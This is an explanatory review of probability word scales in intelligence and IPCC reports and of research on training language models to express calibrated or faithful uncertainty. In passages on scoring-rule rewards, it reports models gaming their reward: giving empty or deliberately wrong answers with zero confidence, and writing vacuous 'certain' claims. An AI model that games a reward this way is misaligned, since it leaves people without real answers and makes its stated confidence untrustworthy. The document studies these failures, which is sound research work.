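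The US ODNI bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, as in "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely", because a reader might merge the two into one very low probability. Chatbots have no such rule, and a reader of a reply such as "I'm fairly confident it's unlikely" has to work out whether "fairly confident" describes the evidence or changes the odds.

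### Do readers use the official meanings?

A published scale does little good if readers don't look at it. David Budescu and colleagues tested this in a large international survey with eight sentences from IPCC reports, two each for "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". One group could click a link to the IPCC's table, and another saw the official numbers in brackets beside each expression. Participants estimated the probability the IPCC authors had in mind. Wintle and colleagues report that the estimates fell within the official band 27% of the time with the link and 40% with the brackets. People given the link opened the table only one time in eight.

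These are poor results. Numbers picked at random between 0 and 100 would fall in the right IPCC band about 22% of the time, because the four bands are 10, 33, 34 and 10 points wide. But the readers weren't guessing at random. The IPCC uses "very likely" and "very unlikely" for more extreme probabilities than most people do. Duan and colleagues collected everyday meanings of these terms, and "very likely" averaged 85%. That is within the American and British bands but outside the IPCC's, so many of the misses may come from the IPCC's scale rather than careless reading.

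Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the American scale. Their 924 participants, about half of them Australian, read eight statements from US intelligence reports. One group saw only the words, a second could click to see the table, a third could hover over the phrase to see its band, and a fourth saw the band printed in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Each participant gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of the probability the authors meant.

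The researchers measured agreement by dividing the overlap between a person's range and the official band by the total span of the two. If someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, their range would share 10 points with the official 5–20%, out of a total span of 19, so agreement would be about 53%. Average agreement was 32% with words alone and 66% with brackets. The clickable table and the hovering label did not substantially improve agreement. In a pilot, only 4 of 12 people had noticed that they could hover, so the researchers added instructions to the main survey.

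Agreement reached only 66% even when the range was printed beside the word, but the measure also marks people down for giving a narrower range. A reader who sees "likely (55–80%)" and answers 60–75% scores only 60%, although the whole answer falls inside the official band. The printed ranges may therefore have worked better than the 66% suggests. We also can't compare that figure with Budescu's 40%, which is the share of best estimates that fell inside the band. In both studies, the numbers helped most when they appeared next to the word.

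### Scales built from ordinary usage

Ho and colleagues tried changing the scale to fit its readers. They built two new scales from the international survey, using the answers that between 331 and 352 Americans gave for each expression on its own. For the first, they plotted people's best estimates for each expression and put the boundaries where the curves for neighboring expressions crossed. For the second, they also used each person's lower and upper limits to calculate how well every probability fitted each expression, and put the boundaries where the next expression became the better fit.

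| Expression | IPCC | From best estimates | From best estimates and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 65–100% | 75–100% |
| Likely | over 66% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |

They then checked how British and Australian participants had interpreted the IPCC sentences. For the British, 27% of best estimates fell within the IPCC's bands, 44% within those of the first new scale and 50% within those of the second. The Australian figures were 25%, 41% and 45%. The new bands are slightly wider on average, but this explains little of the gain, since random numbers would fall within them 25% of the time, compared with 22% for the IPCC's bands.

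In the new scales, "likely" starts at 40% or 45%, so an author could use it for something that probably won't happen. This is partly because the method used only four expressions, with none for an even chance, so "likely" has to extend down to meet "unlikely". Adding a middle term would probably fix this. The larger problem is that half or more of the estimates fell outside even the better-fitting bands. People disagree too much for any single scale to match them all, so a scale based on usage still needs its numbers printed in the text.

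Ho and colleagues repeated the exercise for intelligence, building scales from the answers of 34 Canadian analysts and checking them against those of 27 British ones. These scales also did better than the official American and British ones. The British government has since changed its bands, and says it drew on academic research to match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. The American bands are the same as the official ones the study tested.

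### Do authors keep to them?

The official scales may have less influence on analysts than the rules suggest. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the framework in Directive 203. Analysts often write "likely" and "unlikely", but apparently without consulting the table. One person's recollection can't establish how common the problem is, but it suggests that an auditor shouldn't assume "likely" in a US report means 55–80%. The article proposes four bands instead of seven and criticizes the present scale for demanding judgments to within 5 percentage points, but only the two extreme bands are that narrow. The other five are 10 to 25 points wide.

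A better test is to compare forecasts with what happened. David Mandel and Alan Barnes did this for 1,514 Canadian strategic intelligence forecasts with numerical probabilities. They found that the forecasts were well calibrated overall, and that the errors were mostly due to too little confidence. That is encouraging, because people and language models readily give ranges that are too narrow. But Ho and colleagues report that 29.5% of the forecasts gave a probability of 0 or 100%, which a single miss proves wrong.

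The Canadian result shows what can be learned from a record of numerical forecasts. It doesn't show that analysts who use only words would do as well, or that a word scale makes anyone more accurate. Directive 203 requires US agencies to review their reports against its standards, which include accuracy, but it doesn't require them to count how many "likely" judgments came true. Readers would need that count to know whether analysts are keeping to the 55–80% band.

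Checking the IPCC is harder because many of its statements have no outcome that anyone can observe soon, or at all. Ho and colleagues quote three of the sentences from the survey. One is that hot extremes, heat waves and heavy rainfall will "very likely" become more frequent, which records can test over a few decades. Another is that an abrupt change in a major system of ocean currents is "very unlikely" this century, which can't be confirmed until 2100, although such a change could prove it wrong sooner. The third is about what caused climate changes in the centuries before 1950. More evidence may change scientists' minds about those causes, but because the past can't be rerun, there will be no observed outcome to check the statement against.

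The testable statements also depend on one another. If climate models share an error about how much the planet warms, many "very likely" statements about heat could fail together. Some projections also assume a particular level of emissions, which raises the same difficulty as assuming current law in economic forecasts.

### Would numbers suggest false precision?

The UK government has its analysts use words instead of numbers because most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% might make them look "overly precise". One of Kent's colleagues made the same complaint, comparing him to sociologists who use artificial definitions to give language "a bogus precision". Kent's opponents, whom he called the "poets", wanted to keep phrases such as "may well" and "distinctly possible", which hint at odds the evidence can't support. Kent called this fudging,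 because the writer suggests a probability without taking responsibility for it.

The objection is reasonable against a bare "63%", which may lead readers to think someone calculated it, but it is much weaker against a band such as "likely (55–80%)", which shows that the analyst can't be more exact. Kent had the same concern when he cut his 11 grades to five, and Mastrandrea and colleagues describe the IPCC's boundaries as "fuzzy" for similar reasons. The British policy still uses numbers, since every word on the yardstick has a band, but it puts them in a table that the IPCC survey suggests few readers will consult.

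The Brier score shows how much more readers lose through misunderstanding than through rounding. Suppose an analyst believes that an event has a 60% chance. The lowest, and so best, expected score is then 0.240. A reader who sees "likely" and uses the middle of the American band, 67.5%, can expect 0.246, which is hardly worse. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 95%, as some people do, can expect 0.363. Using the band could prevent this larger error, with only a small loss of precision.

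Numbers also help with serious risks that are less likely than not. Kent noticed that calling a 30% chance of something important "improbable" sounds far more dismissive than the writer intends. A minister may ignore an "unlikely" attack but want to prepare for one with a 30% chance. Writers may also prefer words because they are harder to hold against them. Ho and colleagues mention, in connection with legal terms such as "reasonable doubt", that numbers can increase accountability and expose errors of judgment.

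Kent conceded that many readers are poets too, and that a writer who takes great care over exact odds may give them only a general impression. He wrote that he deplored this but couldn't deny it. The bracketed numerical ranges in Wintle's experiment roughly doubled agreement with the official meanings, which suggests that many of those readers will take in a number if it is right beside the word.

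## Training hedges to match how much a model's own answers vary

A word scale assigns a hedge to each probability, but someone still has to estimate the probability. Kent's analysts used their judgment. For language models, several research teams ask the model the same question many times and count how often its answers agree. They then train the model to choose hedges that match that frequency.

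Most of this work uses the faithfulness measure that Yona and colleagues published in 2024. It compares the decisiveness of each claim (how likely the claim sounds to a reader) with the model's confidence in it (how many of 20 new answers are consistent with it).

Suppose a model writes that Barack Obama is an American politician and adds, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." A reader might give the first claim 100% and the second 50%. If all 20 new answers fit the first claim and 18 fit the second, the gaps are 0 and 0.4, so

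faithfulness = 1 − (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.8.

The model loses points here for hedging too much, since it gives the same year nine times in ten. Answers count as different only if they contradict each other, so "Hawaii" and "Honolulu" would count as the same birthplace. A second language model rates how confident the wording sounds and checks the answers for contradictions.

### A score that an unvarying hedge can beat

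A model that never hedges has an average faithfulness equal to its average confidence, so it scores well on easy questions. To correct for this, Yona and colleagues sort the answers into ten bins by confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and then average the ten results. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5 on this measure.

The five versions of GPT and Gemini tested in 2024, all since replaced, scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with a plain prompt because they didn't hedge at all. Asking them to hedge raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one of the two sets of questions. Even then, the models often hedged answers they gave consistently and stated inconsistent ones without hedging.

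Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline score for wording that ignores the model's confidence, but that is too low. If a model begins every answer with "It's possible that", readers might take it to mean 50%. The gap between that 50% and the model's confidence is 0.5 when its confidence is 0 or 100%, zero when it is 50%, and 0.25 on average across the bins. The model therefore scores 0.75, better than any model in the 2024 study, although users can't tell from its hedges which answers to trust.

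### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, train a model on its own answers after adding hedges to them. One of their examples is the question "Who pushed Big Bird?" With invented numbers, the method works like this:

1. Ask the model the question ten times. Suppose six answers blame Elmo, three blame Grover and one blames Oscar.
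2. Compare each answer with the other nine. Each Elmo answer agrees with five of them, so its confidence is 56%. The figure is 22% for Grover and zero for Oscar.
3. Find the matching hedge on a word scale, which Eikema and colleagues based on Vogel and colleagues' review of what people mean by such words. Elmo gets "likely" (55–70%), Grover "unlikely" (20–30%) and Oscar "impossible" (0–10%).
4. Add the hedge to the answer. Another language model can weave it in ("It is likely that Elmo pushed Big Bird"), or a template can put "It is likely" at the end.
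5. Do this for thousands of questions, then fine-tune the model on all the hedged answers.

No step uses the correct answer. Elmo is still the culprit in six of every ten training answers, so the model should keep blaming him at that rate and change only its wording. After training, it can hedge a single answer without resampling.

Eikema and colleagues used 5,654 trivia questions from the PopQA data set and tested three small open models. Generating the data took 15 hours and training each model about 2.5 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The table shows the binned faithfulness scores on other PopQA questions.

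| Model | Plain prompt | Asked to hedge | Trained, hedge woven in | Trained, hedge at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

These are large gains over the untrained models, but only two of the six trained versions beat the 0.75 that a model could get by always saying "It's possible". The training evidently taught the models more than to repeat one hedge. In one example, the largest model said Woody Allen was anywhere from "quite likely" to "certain" to have directed a film, and called a stray name "almost impossible". The correlation between decisiveness and confidence would better show how much the model learned.

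The word scale made little difference. The largest model scored 0.80 with a second scale, which used phrases such as "good chance" and "highly probable". Under this method, the probability comes from the model's own answers, but whoever trains the model decides which word goes with each probability.

The low end of the scale produces some strange answers. On PopQA, the largest model used "impossible" in 34% of its woven-in answers and "almost impossible" in another 20%. If someone asks who directed a film and the model replies that it's impossible that a certain person did, they will take that as a denial. But low agreement means the model produces many different names, none of them often. "I don't know, but one guess is" would describe that much better.

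This also affects the reported accuracy. Eikema and colleagues counted an answer as right if it contained the correct name, so "It is impossible that" followed by the right director would count as right. By this lenient test, the largest model lost 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points compared with the plain prompt, depending on the questions and the version. The loss was larger compared with the prompt that asked for hedges, at up to 6.9 points.

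A later test found a much larger loss of accuracy for one model. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to two other models and measured accuracy across ten sets of questions, including mathematics. Llama 3.1 8B stayed at 31%, but Qwen3-8B fell from 55% to 38%. The training data covered only short trivia answers, which may be why accuracy fell so much in a model that had been good at other things.

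The hedges can also go out of date. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues point out that training examples are fixed while the model's knowledge keeps changing. If a developer later teaches the model who directed the film, the old example still trains it to sound unsure. They also warn that a model might learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions someone obscure, instead of using its own uncertainty.

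### Training the number first

Liu and colleagues first train a model to put a confidence score on each sentence it writes, rewarding scores that match how well the sentence agrees with the model's other answers. A second model then turns the scores into hedges suited to the audience, so a developer can change the style without repeating the expensive first step.

During the first stage, the model also has to predict what share of its sentences have a faithful score. If it predicts 90% and the true share is 50%, the squared error is 0.16. When an answer is more faithful than average, training multiplies its faithfulness advantage by 2 minus the squared error, which is 1.84 in this example. A perfect prediction would double the advantage.

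Liu and colleagues report a revised score that averages faithfulness over only the levels of confidence a model shows. On short answers, a model that always used the same hedge, from the middle of that range, would still score at least 0.75. Their method, including the rewriting, raised Llama 3.1 8B from 0.60 to 0.82 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83, both clearly above 0.75. Accuracy rose too, by 10 points for Llama and 2 for Qwen, but the reward also counted correct answers, so faithful hedging may not be the cause.

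Larger models without such training did worse. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.61, even with a prompt designed to make their hedges more faithful. Newer models have since replaced both, but two years after the first study, leading models still scored lower on this measure than hedging every answer with "It's possible" would.

### Using people's ratings and past mistakes

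Human ratings can help match wording to numbers more accurately. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had four language models write hedged answers and paid people to rate how confident 10,000 of them sounded. They used the ratings to train a small model that converts a sentence into a number. Its typical error was about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 17 for GPT-5 using a prompt like Yona and colleagues'. A judge with a 17-point error would make any faithfulness score that depends on it less accurate.

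The 7-point figure makes the result look somewhat better than it is. Tao and colleagues discarded ratings far from the average for each confidence level and kept only about a quarter of the 50,000 they collected. Some of the discarded ratings may have reflected real disagreement, since Tao and colleagues say that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70%.

Tao and colleagues then taught Qwen3-8B to express confidence levels derived from its own answers, as in Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, rather than from the human ratings. They chose among five levels based on how much the meanings of ten answers from the model varied. But the training sentences came from larger models that had seen the correct answer, so Qwen learned to hedge correct answers it might never have given, rather than its own answers.

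Tao and colleagues tested calibration, not faithfulness. On everyday search questions, training reduced the average gap between the confidence in Qwen's wording and its accuracy from 44 to 28 points. On a much harder set, the gap fell only from 78 to 76, and simply asking the untrained model to hedge produced a smaller gap of 72.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* rewrites the model's answers without changing the model. It represents each hedge by a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1. The curve's mean is the average probability readers give the hedge, and its concentration shows how much they agree. A group of readers could give "likely" and "possible" similar average probabilities but agree much more about one than the other.

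Suppose 14 of a model's 20 answers to a question share a meaning. The method starts with a mean of 14/20, or 70%, and corrects it with a formula fitted to earlier right and wrong answers:

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = w × ln(p/(1 − p)) + b.

If the fitted values are w = 1 and b = −1, then 70% becomes 46%. The program finds five hedges whose curves lie close to the corrected curve, and a language model uses them to rewrite the answer. The new hedge is less faithful in Yona and colleagues' sense, because the model's answers agree with each other 70% of the time, but it better indicates whether the answer is right.

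Starting from agreement between answers, this method reduced calibration error by 45% to 59% on three sets of questions. When the researchers fitted the formula on one set and used it on another, the error fell by 30% to 62%. However, they used three small language models in place of human readers, both to build the list of hedges and to test the rewritten answers. They checked these models against Tao and colleagues' human ratings, but a test with new human readers would be more convincing.

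With 20 answers, the concentration is always 20, whether or not the answers agree, and it is unrelated to how readers interpret words. Matching it to a hedge's concentration therefore doesn't find words that people understand in the same way.

### Reading the spread of a number

For numerical answers, the spread of the model's answers takes the place of agreement between them. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, estimated this spread without generating the answers each time. They gave a small older model, Llama 2 7B, a series of numbers to continue and recorded its internal activity just before it produced the next one. They also had it produce 100 possible next numbers. They then trained a probe to predict the quantiles of those 100 numbers from the internal activity.

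The probe learns from a penalty called the pinball loss. For quantile level τ, a predicted quantile q and a sampled number y, it is

τ(y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below it.

The interval score for a 90% range is exactly 20 times the sum of the losses for the 5% and 95% quantiles. Here y is one of the model's own answers instead of the true value, so the best range runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile of the model's answers.

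On artificial series, the probe's 90% ranges contained about 91% of the model's answers. On real data, they contained 88% when the probe had trained on other series from the same collections, 82% on unfamiliar collections and 68% when it had trained only on artificial series. None of these figures measures how often the ranges contained the true next value. If a model's answers cluster tightly around a wrong number, a narrow range can contain most of them and still miss the true value.

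Someone could ask the model to state a range, which Piskorz and colleagues didn't do, and count how many of its sampled numbers fall inside. If a "90%" range held only 60% of them, it would be too narrow for how much the model's own answers vary, and we could tell before knowing the outcome. If a range had no stated level, the share of sampled numbers inside it would be its implied level.

The comparison works only if the samples reflect the range of what might happen. A model asked how many heads to expect in 100 coin tosses should answer 50 every time. Those answers have no spread, yet the correct 90% range runs from about 42 to 58. Asking GPT-5.1 repeatedly for its best estimate of Montreal's population has the same flaw, because it measures how much the estimate varies and leaves out most of what could happen by 2027. Each prompt would have to ask for a possible future figure, as Piskorz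 and colleagues in effect did by having the model continue a series. Hedges on forecasts raise the same problem. A model that thinks rain has a 30% chance may say "no rain" in all 20 answers, and the measure would then score "probably no rain" as too cautious.

### Which internal measure counts

Resampling is one of several ways to estimate a model's confidence, and they can disagree. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write out long chains of reasoning. It compared how decisively each step was worded with three measures of confidence: the model's internal activity, the probabilities it gave to possible next pieces of text, and ten new attempts at the same step. Across whole chains, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the measure based on probabilities but only 0.10 with the one based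 on new attempts.

Some of the conversions are also arbitrary. The measure based on text probabilities has no natural upper limit, so Gani and colleagues divide it by 8 and cap the result at 1. Dividing by 10 would lower most of the confidence values and change the faithfulness scores, even if the model behaved the same way. A developer who wants to claim that a model hedges faithfully should have to name the measure in advance, as a forecaster has to name the coverage level.

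Gani and colleagues found that training two small models on long chains of reasoning made their wording more cautious without a matching drop in internal confidence. On graduate-level science questions, Llama 3.1 8B's decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while both measures of its internal confidence rose slightly. The model had presumably picked up the "wait, let me check" style of its training examples.

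### When a model agrees with itself and is wrong

Hedges that perfectly match how often a model agrees with itself can still mislead, because the model may repeat the same mistake. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) asked three small models financial questions, repeating each question eight times. Qwen3-8B was the most accurate, but it gave the same wrong answer every time on 19% of questions. It was unanimous on 82% of questions, so about 23% of its unanimous answers were wrong. Under the word scale in Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, it would have called all its unanimous answers "certain". Llama 3.1 8B was less accurate, but it gave the same wrong answer every time on only 5% of questions.

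Larger models do this too. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), several people ran the same difficult science questions through OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In 28% of cases, the model's answers were unanimous and wrong for every one of them. Part of that agreement came from the model's tendency to avoid option D in multiple-choice questions, and a few of the answers listed as correct may be wrong, but neither problem makes agreement a better guide to the truth.

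Reasoning seems to make models more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected 74,944 answers from the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. Checking whether a model's answers agree may therefore become a less reliable way to detect errors, even as reasoning improves the answers.

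Other internal signals may catch some of these errors. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked at answers that two small models had assigned very high probability. Agreement across ten attempts barely separated right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. The spread of the probabilities in each model's final layer scored 0.69 and 0.73, which is useful but would still miss many errors.

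### Does "I'm confident" mean "I'd say it again"?

Eikema and colleagues accept that their method doesn't stop a model from being confidently wrong. They leave accuracy to earlier training or to tools such as search, and use hedges only to report the uncertainty that remains. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) similarly distinguishes answers that change from one prompt to the next, which hide the model's uncertainty, from persistent errors, which spread misinformation. It calls for a different remedy for each.

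Yona and colleagues (2026) go further and redefine a hallucination as an error stated with confidence. A model that can't reliably tell its right answers from its wrong ones can avoid errors only by declining to answer. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time, cutting the error rate to 5% means discarding 52% of the right answers. The model can keep those answers if it hedges and presents them as hypotheses, much as a doctor distinguishes a suspicion from a firm diagnosis. Yona and colleagues take "I am confident" to mean that the model would probably give the same answer again.

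This is a good reason to hedge rather than stay silent, but a weaker reason to base the hedge only on how often the model's answers agree, because readers will usually take "I'm confident" to mean that the answer is probably true. Yona and colleagues also interpret decisiveness this way, but their measure compares it with how often the model gives the same answer. The hedge helps the reader only to the extent that the answers the model repeats are also correct.

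In their 2024 paper, they object that calibration would force a model to hedge everything equally if it can't tell which of its answers are right. That follows only if agreement among the answers carries no information about accuracy, and it usually carries some. A correction like the one in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* keeps that information. If unanimous answers are right 77% of the time and answers with 60% agreement are right 40% of the time, the model can say 77% and 40%. Users can still see which answers are more likely to be right, and they get more accurate probabilities. No correction based on agreement can pick out the 23 wrong answers among 100 unanimous ones, but saying "77%" warns users that some are wrong.

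That correction requires a record of correct answers. Faithfulness can be useful where there isn't one, because anyone who can query a model can ask it the same question again and see whether the answers match its hedges. Eikema and colleagues put the cost at about $25 for 1,000 questions with 20 repeats each, using GPT-5 as the judge. An outside auditor could afford to repeat the check after every update, and it would catch a model that sounds certain while giving a different answer each time.

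## Training with scoring rules, from stated probabilities to ranges

When a developer knows the correct answers to its training questions, it can train a model's confidence to match how often the model is right. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-3. They collected its answers to about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, then trained it to state a confidence equal to its accuracy on each type of problem. If it got 30% of three-digit subtractions right, every answer of that type had a label of 30%, including the correct ones. Numbers worked about as well as a scale of five words, from "lowest" to "highest". (Meaningless names for the five levels worked slightly better than the real words.)

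The trained model then faced unfamiliar problems, such as naming a prime number below 208. On problems with several right answers, its Brier score was 0.22, against 0.34 for always stating one fixed probability based on the training problems. Its stated probabilities were still too low, because it got far more of these problems right than the ones it had trained on. The training gave no advantage on multiplication and division, where the model scored 0.155 and the fixed probability scored 0.153. Lin and colleagues used this method because it was easy to run on OpenAI's service, though they considered reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule more principled.

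### Subtracting a penalty for misplaced confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each question several times, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. Developers of reasoning models often give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as knowledge, and a confident error costs no more than a hesitant one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q with its answer, and subtract the Brier score:

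reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With a stated confidence of 90%, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model earns the most by stating its true chance of being right. That leaves p², which is larger for more likely answers, so the model should also choose its most likely answer. Suppose one answer has a 70% chance of being right and another has 20%. Giving the first with 70% confidence earns 0.49 on average, and claiming 90% lowers that to 0.45. Giving the second with 20% confidence earns only 0.04.

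Without the reward for being right, a model could get a perfect score of 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, while an honest 70% answer would average −0.21. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

The choice of scoring rule also matters, because a logarithmic penalty can make it better for a model to give a wrong answer on purpose. If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, the expected reward for answering honestly is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative for any p between zero and about 65%. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns zero. In a simple guessing game with five options, a model trained with this penalty almost always named an option that didn't exist, with zero confidence. The same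 model trained with the Brier penalty guessed right 34% of the time. On ordinary factual questions, though, the logarithmic version didn't do this and was only slightly less accurate than the Brier version (59.5% against 62.1%).

### What calibration rewards achieved

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the small open model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the key paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The table shows results on other HotpotQA questions and on six question sets covering different subjects. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

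| Training | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other sets: right | Other sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 53 | 53% | 40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63% | 37 | 54% | 46 |
| Same, minus the Brier score | 62% | 3 | 56% | 21 |

The penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. The model trained only to be right stated 90% to 100% confidence nearly every time. Prompting that model to analyze its uncertainty before giving a number reduced its calibration error only from 37 to 34 points, so most of the improvement came from the reward. The gain was smaller for the newer Qwen3-8B, whose calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 36 points to 23.

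CommonsenseQA, one of the six other sets, could easily mislead a developer. All the models got about 90% of its questions right, so the model that was always about 90% sure looked well calibrated. Its confidence was no better there than on the other sets, and it matched the model's accuracy only because the questions happened to be that easy.

Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model reports its own uncertainty. Lin and colleagues point out that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs. Damani and colleagues tested consistency by checking whether a model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers to the same question added up to more than 100%. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but were often higher on new subjects.

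### Several answers at once

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to three different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the three confidences. In one example, the model reads a patient's symptoms and gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%.

On a set of medical questions for which several diagnoses could count as right, the model's first answer had a calibration error of 1 point, compared with 16 points for a model trained to give three answers without the penalty. But its first answer was right only 43% of the time, while a model trained with the penalty to give a single answer was right 55% of the time.

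The method did worse on difficult HotpotQA questions with only one right answer. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, even though the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. Its first answer had a calibration error of 31 points, compared with 13 for the single-answer version. The incentive to correct this was small. If each answer has a 10% chance of being right, stating 40%, 30% and 30% instead of 10% three times lowers the reward by only about 0.06 on average, while each right answer adds 1.

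### Rewarding what the reader comes to believe

These methods train a number, but most chatbot answers express doubt in ordinary sentences. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, train the sentences themselves, using a simulated reader:

1. Turn a quiz question into a request for a paragraph, for example about the classic novel whose young hero hides in an apple barrel aboard a ship.
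2. Have the model write the paragraph.
3. Give the question and the paragraph to the simulated reader, a pair of smaller models. One lists the possible answers in the paragraph, and the other gives each a probability.
4. Reward the writer with the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer.

For this request, the trained model gave *Treasure Island* a 75% chance, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15% and *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* 5%. The correct answer is *Treasure Island*. A reader who accepts the model's figures assigns it a probability of 75%, so the reward is ln 0.75, or −0.29. If the correct answer had been *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the reward would have been −1.90. Deliberate errors don't raise the reward here, even with a logarithmic score, because the reward depends on the probability assigned to the correct answer, not on the model's confidence in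 the answer it states.

Under this method, a hedge comes to mean whatever probability the simulated reader infers from it. If that reader takes "I'm fairly sure" to mean 80%, the model scores best on average by using the phrase for claims with an 80% chance of being right. Nobody has to publish a scale matching phrases to probabilities, but the developer in effect chooses one by choosing the simulated reader.

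Band and colleagues first fine-tuned a small model, Llama 2 7B, on summaries of its own repeated answers, so that its hedges reflected how often it agreed with itself. They then trained it with the reader's reward. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the confidence readers took from the text and how often the answer or claim was right.

| Test | Trained for accuracy | Self-agreement only | With the reader's reward |
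|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, simulated readers | 37 | 17 | 11 |
| Trivia, human readers | 40 | 16 | 12 |
| Science exam questions | 44 | 31 | 21 |
| Biomedical questions | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| Biographies | 60 | 30 | 27 |

The model was about as accurate as the one trained for accuracy, or more so. The close match between human and simulated readers is encouraging, but the task was easy for the people. Band and colleagues told them to ignore what they already knew, and many of the model's hedges were percentages, which leave little to interpret. The experiment therefore supports using a simulated reader for "75%" much more than for "probably". Band and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest studying ambiguous hedges next. If half of the real readers take "likely" to mean 60% and the other half 90%, a model cannot use the word in a way that is calibrated for both groups.

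The trained model also wrote some empty sentences. It was "certain" that *Treasure Island* had become beloved by generations of readers, which is true but doesn't help identify the book. In biographies, 47% of its claims were right, compared with 40% for the model trained for accuracy, and Band and colleagues attribute such gains to less precise claims. People also give up precision for accuracy when they widen a range to be safe. The reader's reward discourages vagueness only when it replaces information needed for the quiz question.

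### Using the interval score as a reward

To train a model to give honest ranges, a developer could use the negative of the interval score as the reward. Suppose the developer asks for 90% ranges, the true value is 100, and the model makes four attempts.

| Range | Interval score | Compared with the average of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| 95–105 | 10 | 45 better |
| 90–110 | 20 | 35 better |
| 60–140 | 80 | 25 worse |
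| 105–115 | 110 | 55 worse |

Training would make the first two attempts more likely. On any one question, the narrowest range that contains the truth always scores best, so the model can't learn from a single outcome how wide its range should be. It learns the right width, from its 5% quantile to its 95% quantile, only over thousands of questions, as the penalties for misses add up.

The pinball loss, applied to each end of the range, would give the same incentive. Researchers commonly use it to evaluate forecasts given as quantiles, according to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026). Using it as a reward would be a small change. Lin and colleagues noted in 2022 that a model could describe a continuous distribution in words, although they trained theirs to state only single probabilities.

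*Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) trains a model with interval scores at named coverage levels and adds a penalty when observed coverage is too far from the named level. But the model analyzes tables of data and isn't a language model. Three other studies from 2026 come close to this approach with language models.

### Learning a distribution from repeated answers

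Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, have a model predict the same quantity 12 times and score all 12 numbers together. They use the continuous ranked probability score, with the sign reversed so that higher is better:

reward = −(average distance from the truth) + ½ × (average distance between predictions).

The second term keeps the predictions from all clustering at one value. To divide the reward among the predictions, Park and colleagues calculate how much it changes when they remove each one. In their example, the truth is 5 and the predictions are 3, 4 and 8. Removing 3 lowers the reward by 0.11, while removing either 4 or 8 lowers it by 0.36. The 8 is furthest from the truth, so a reward based on squared error would rank it last, but here it earns more than the 3 because it is the only prediction above 5.

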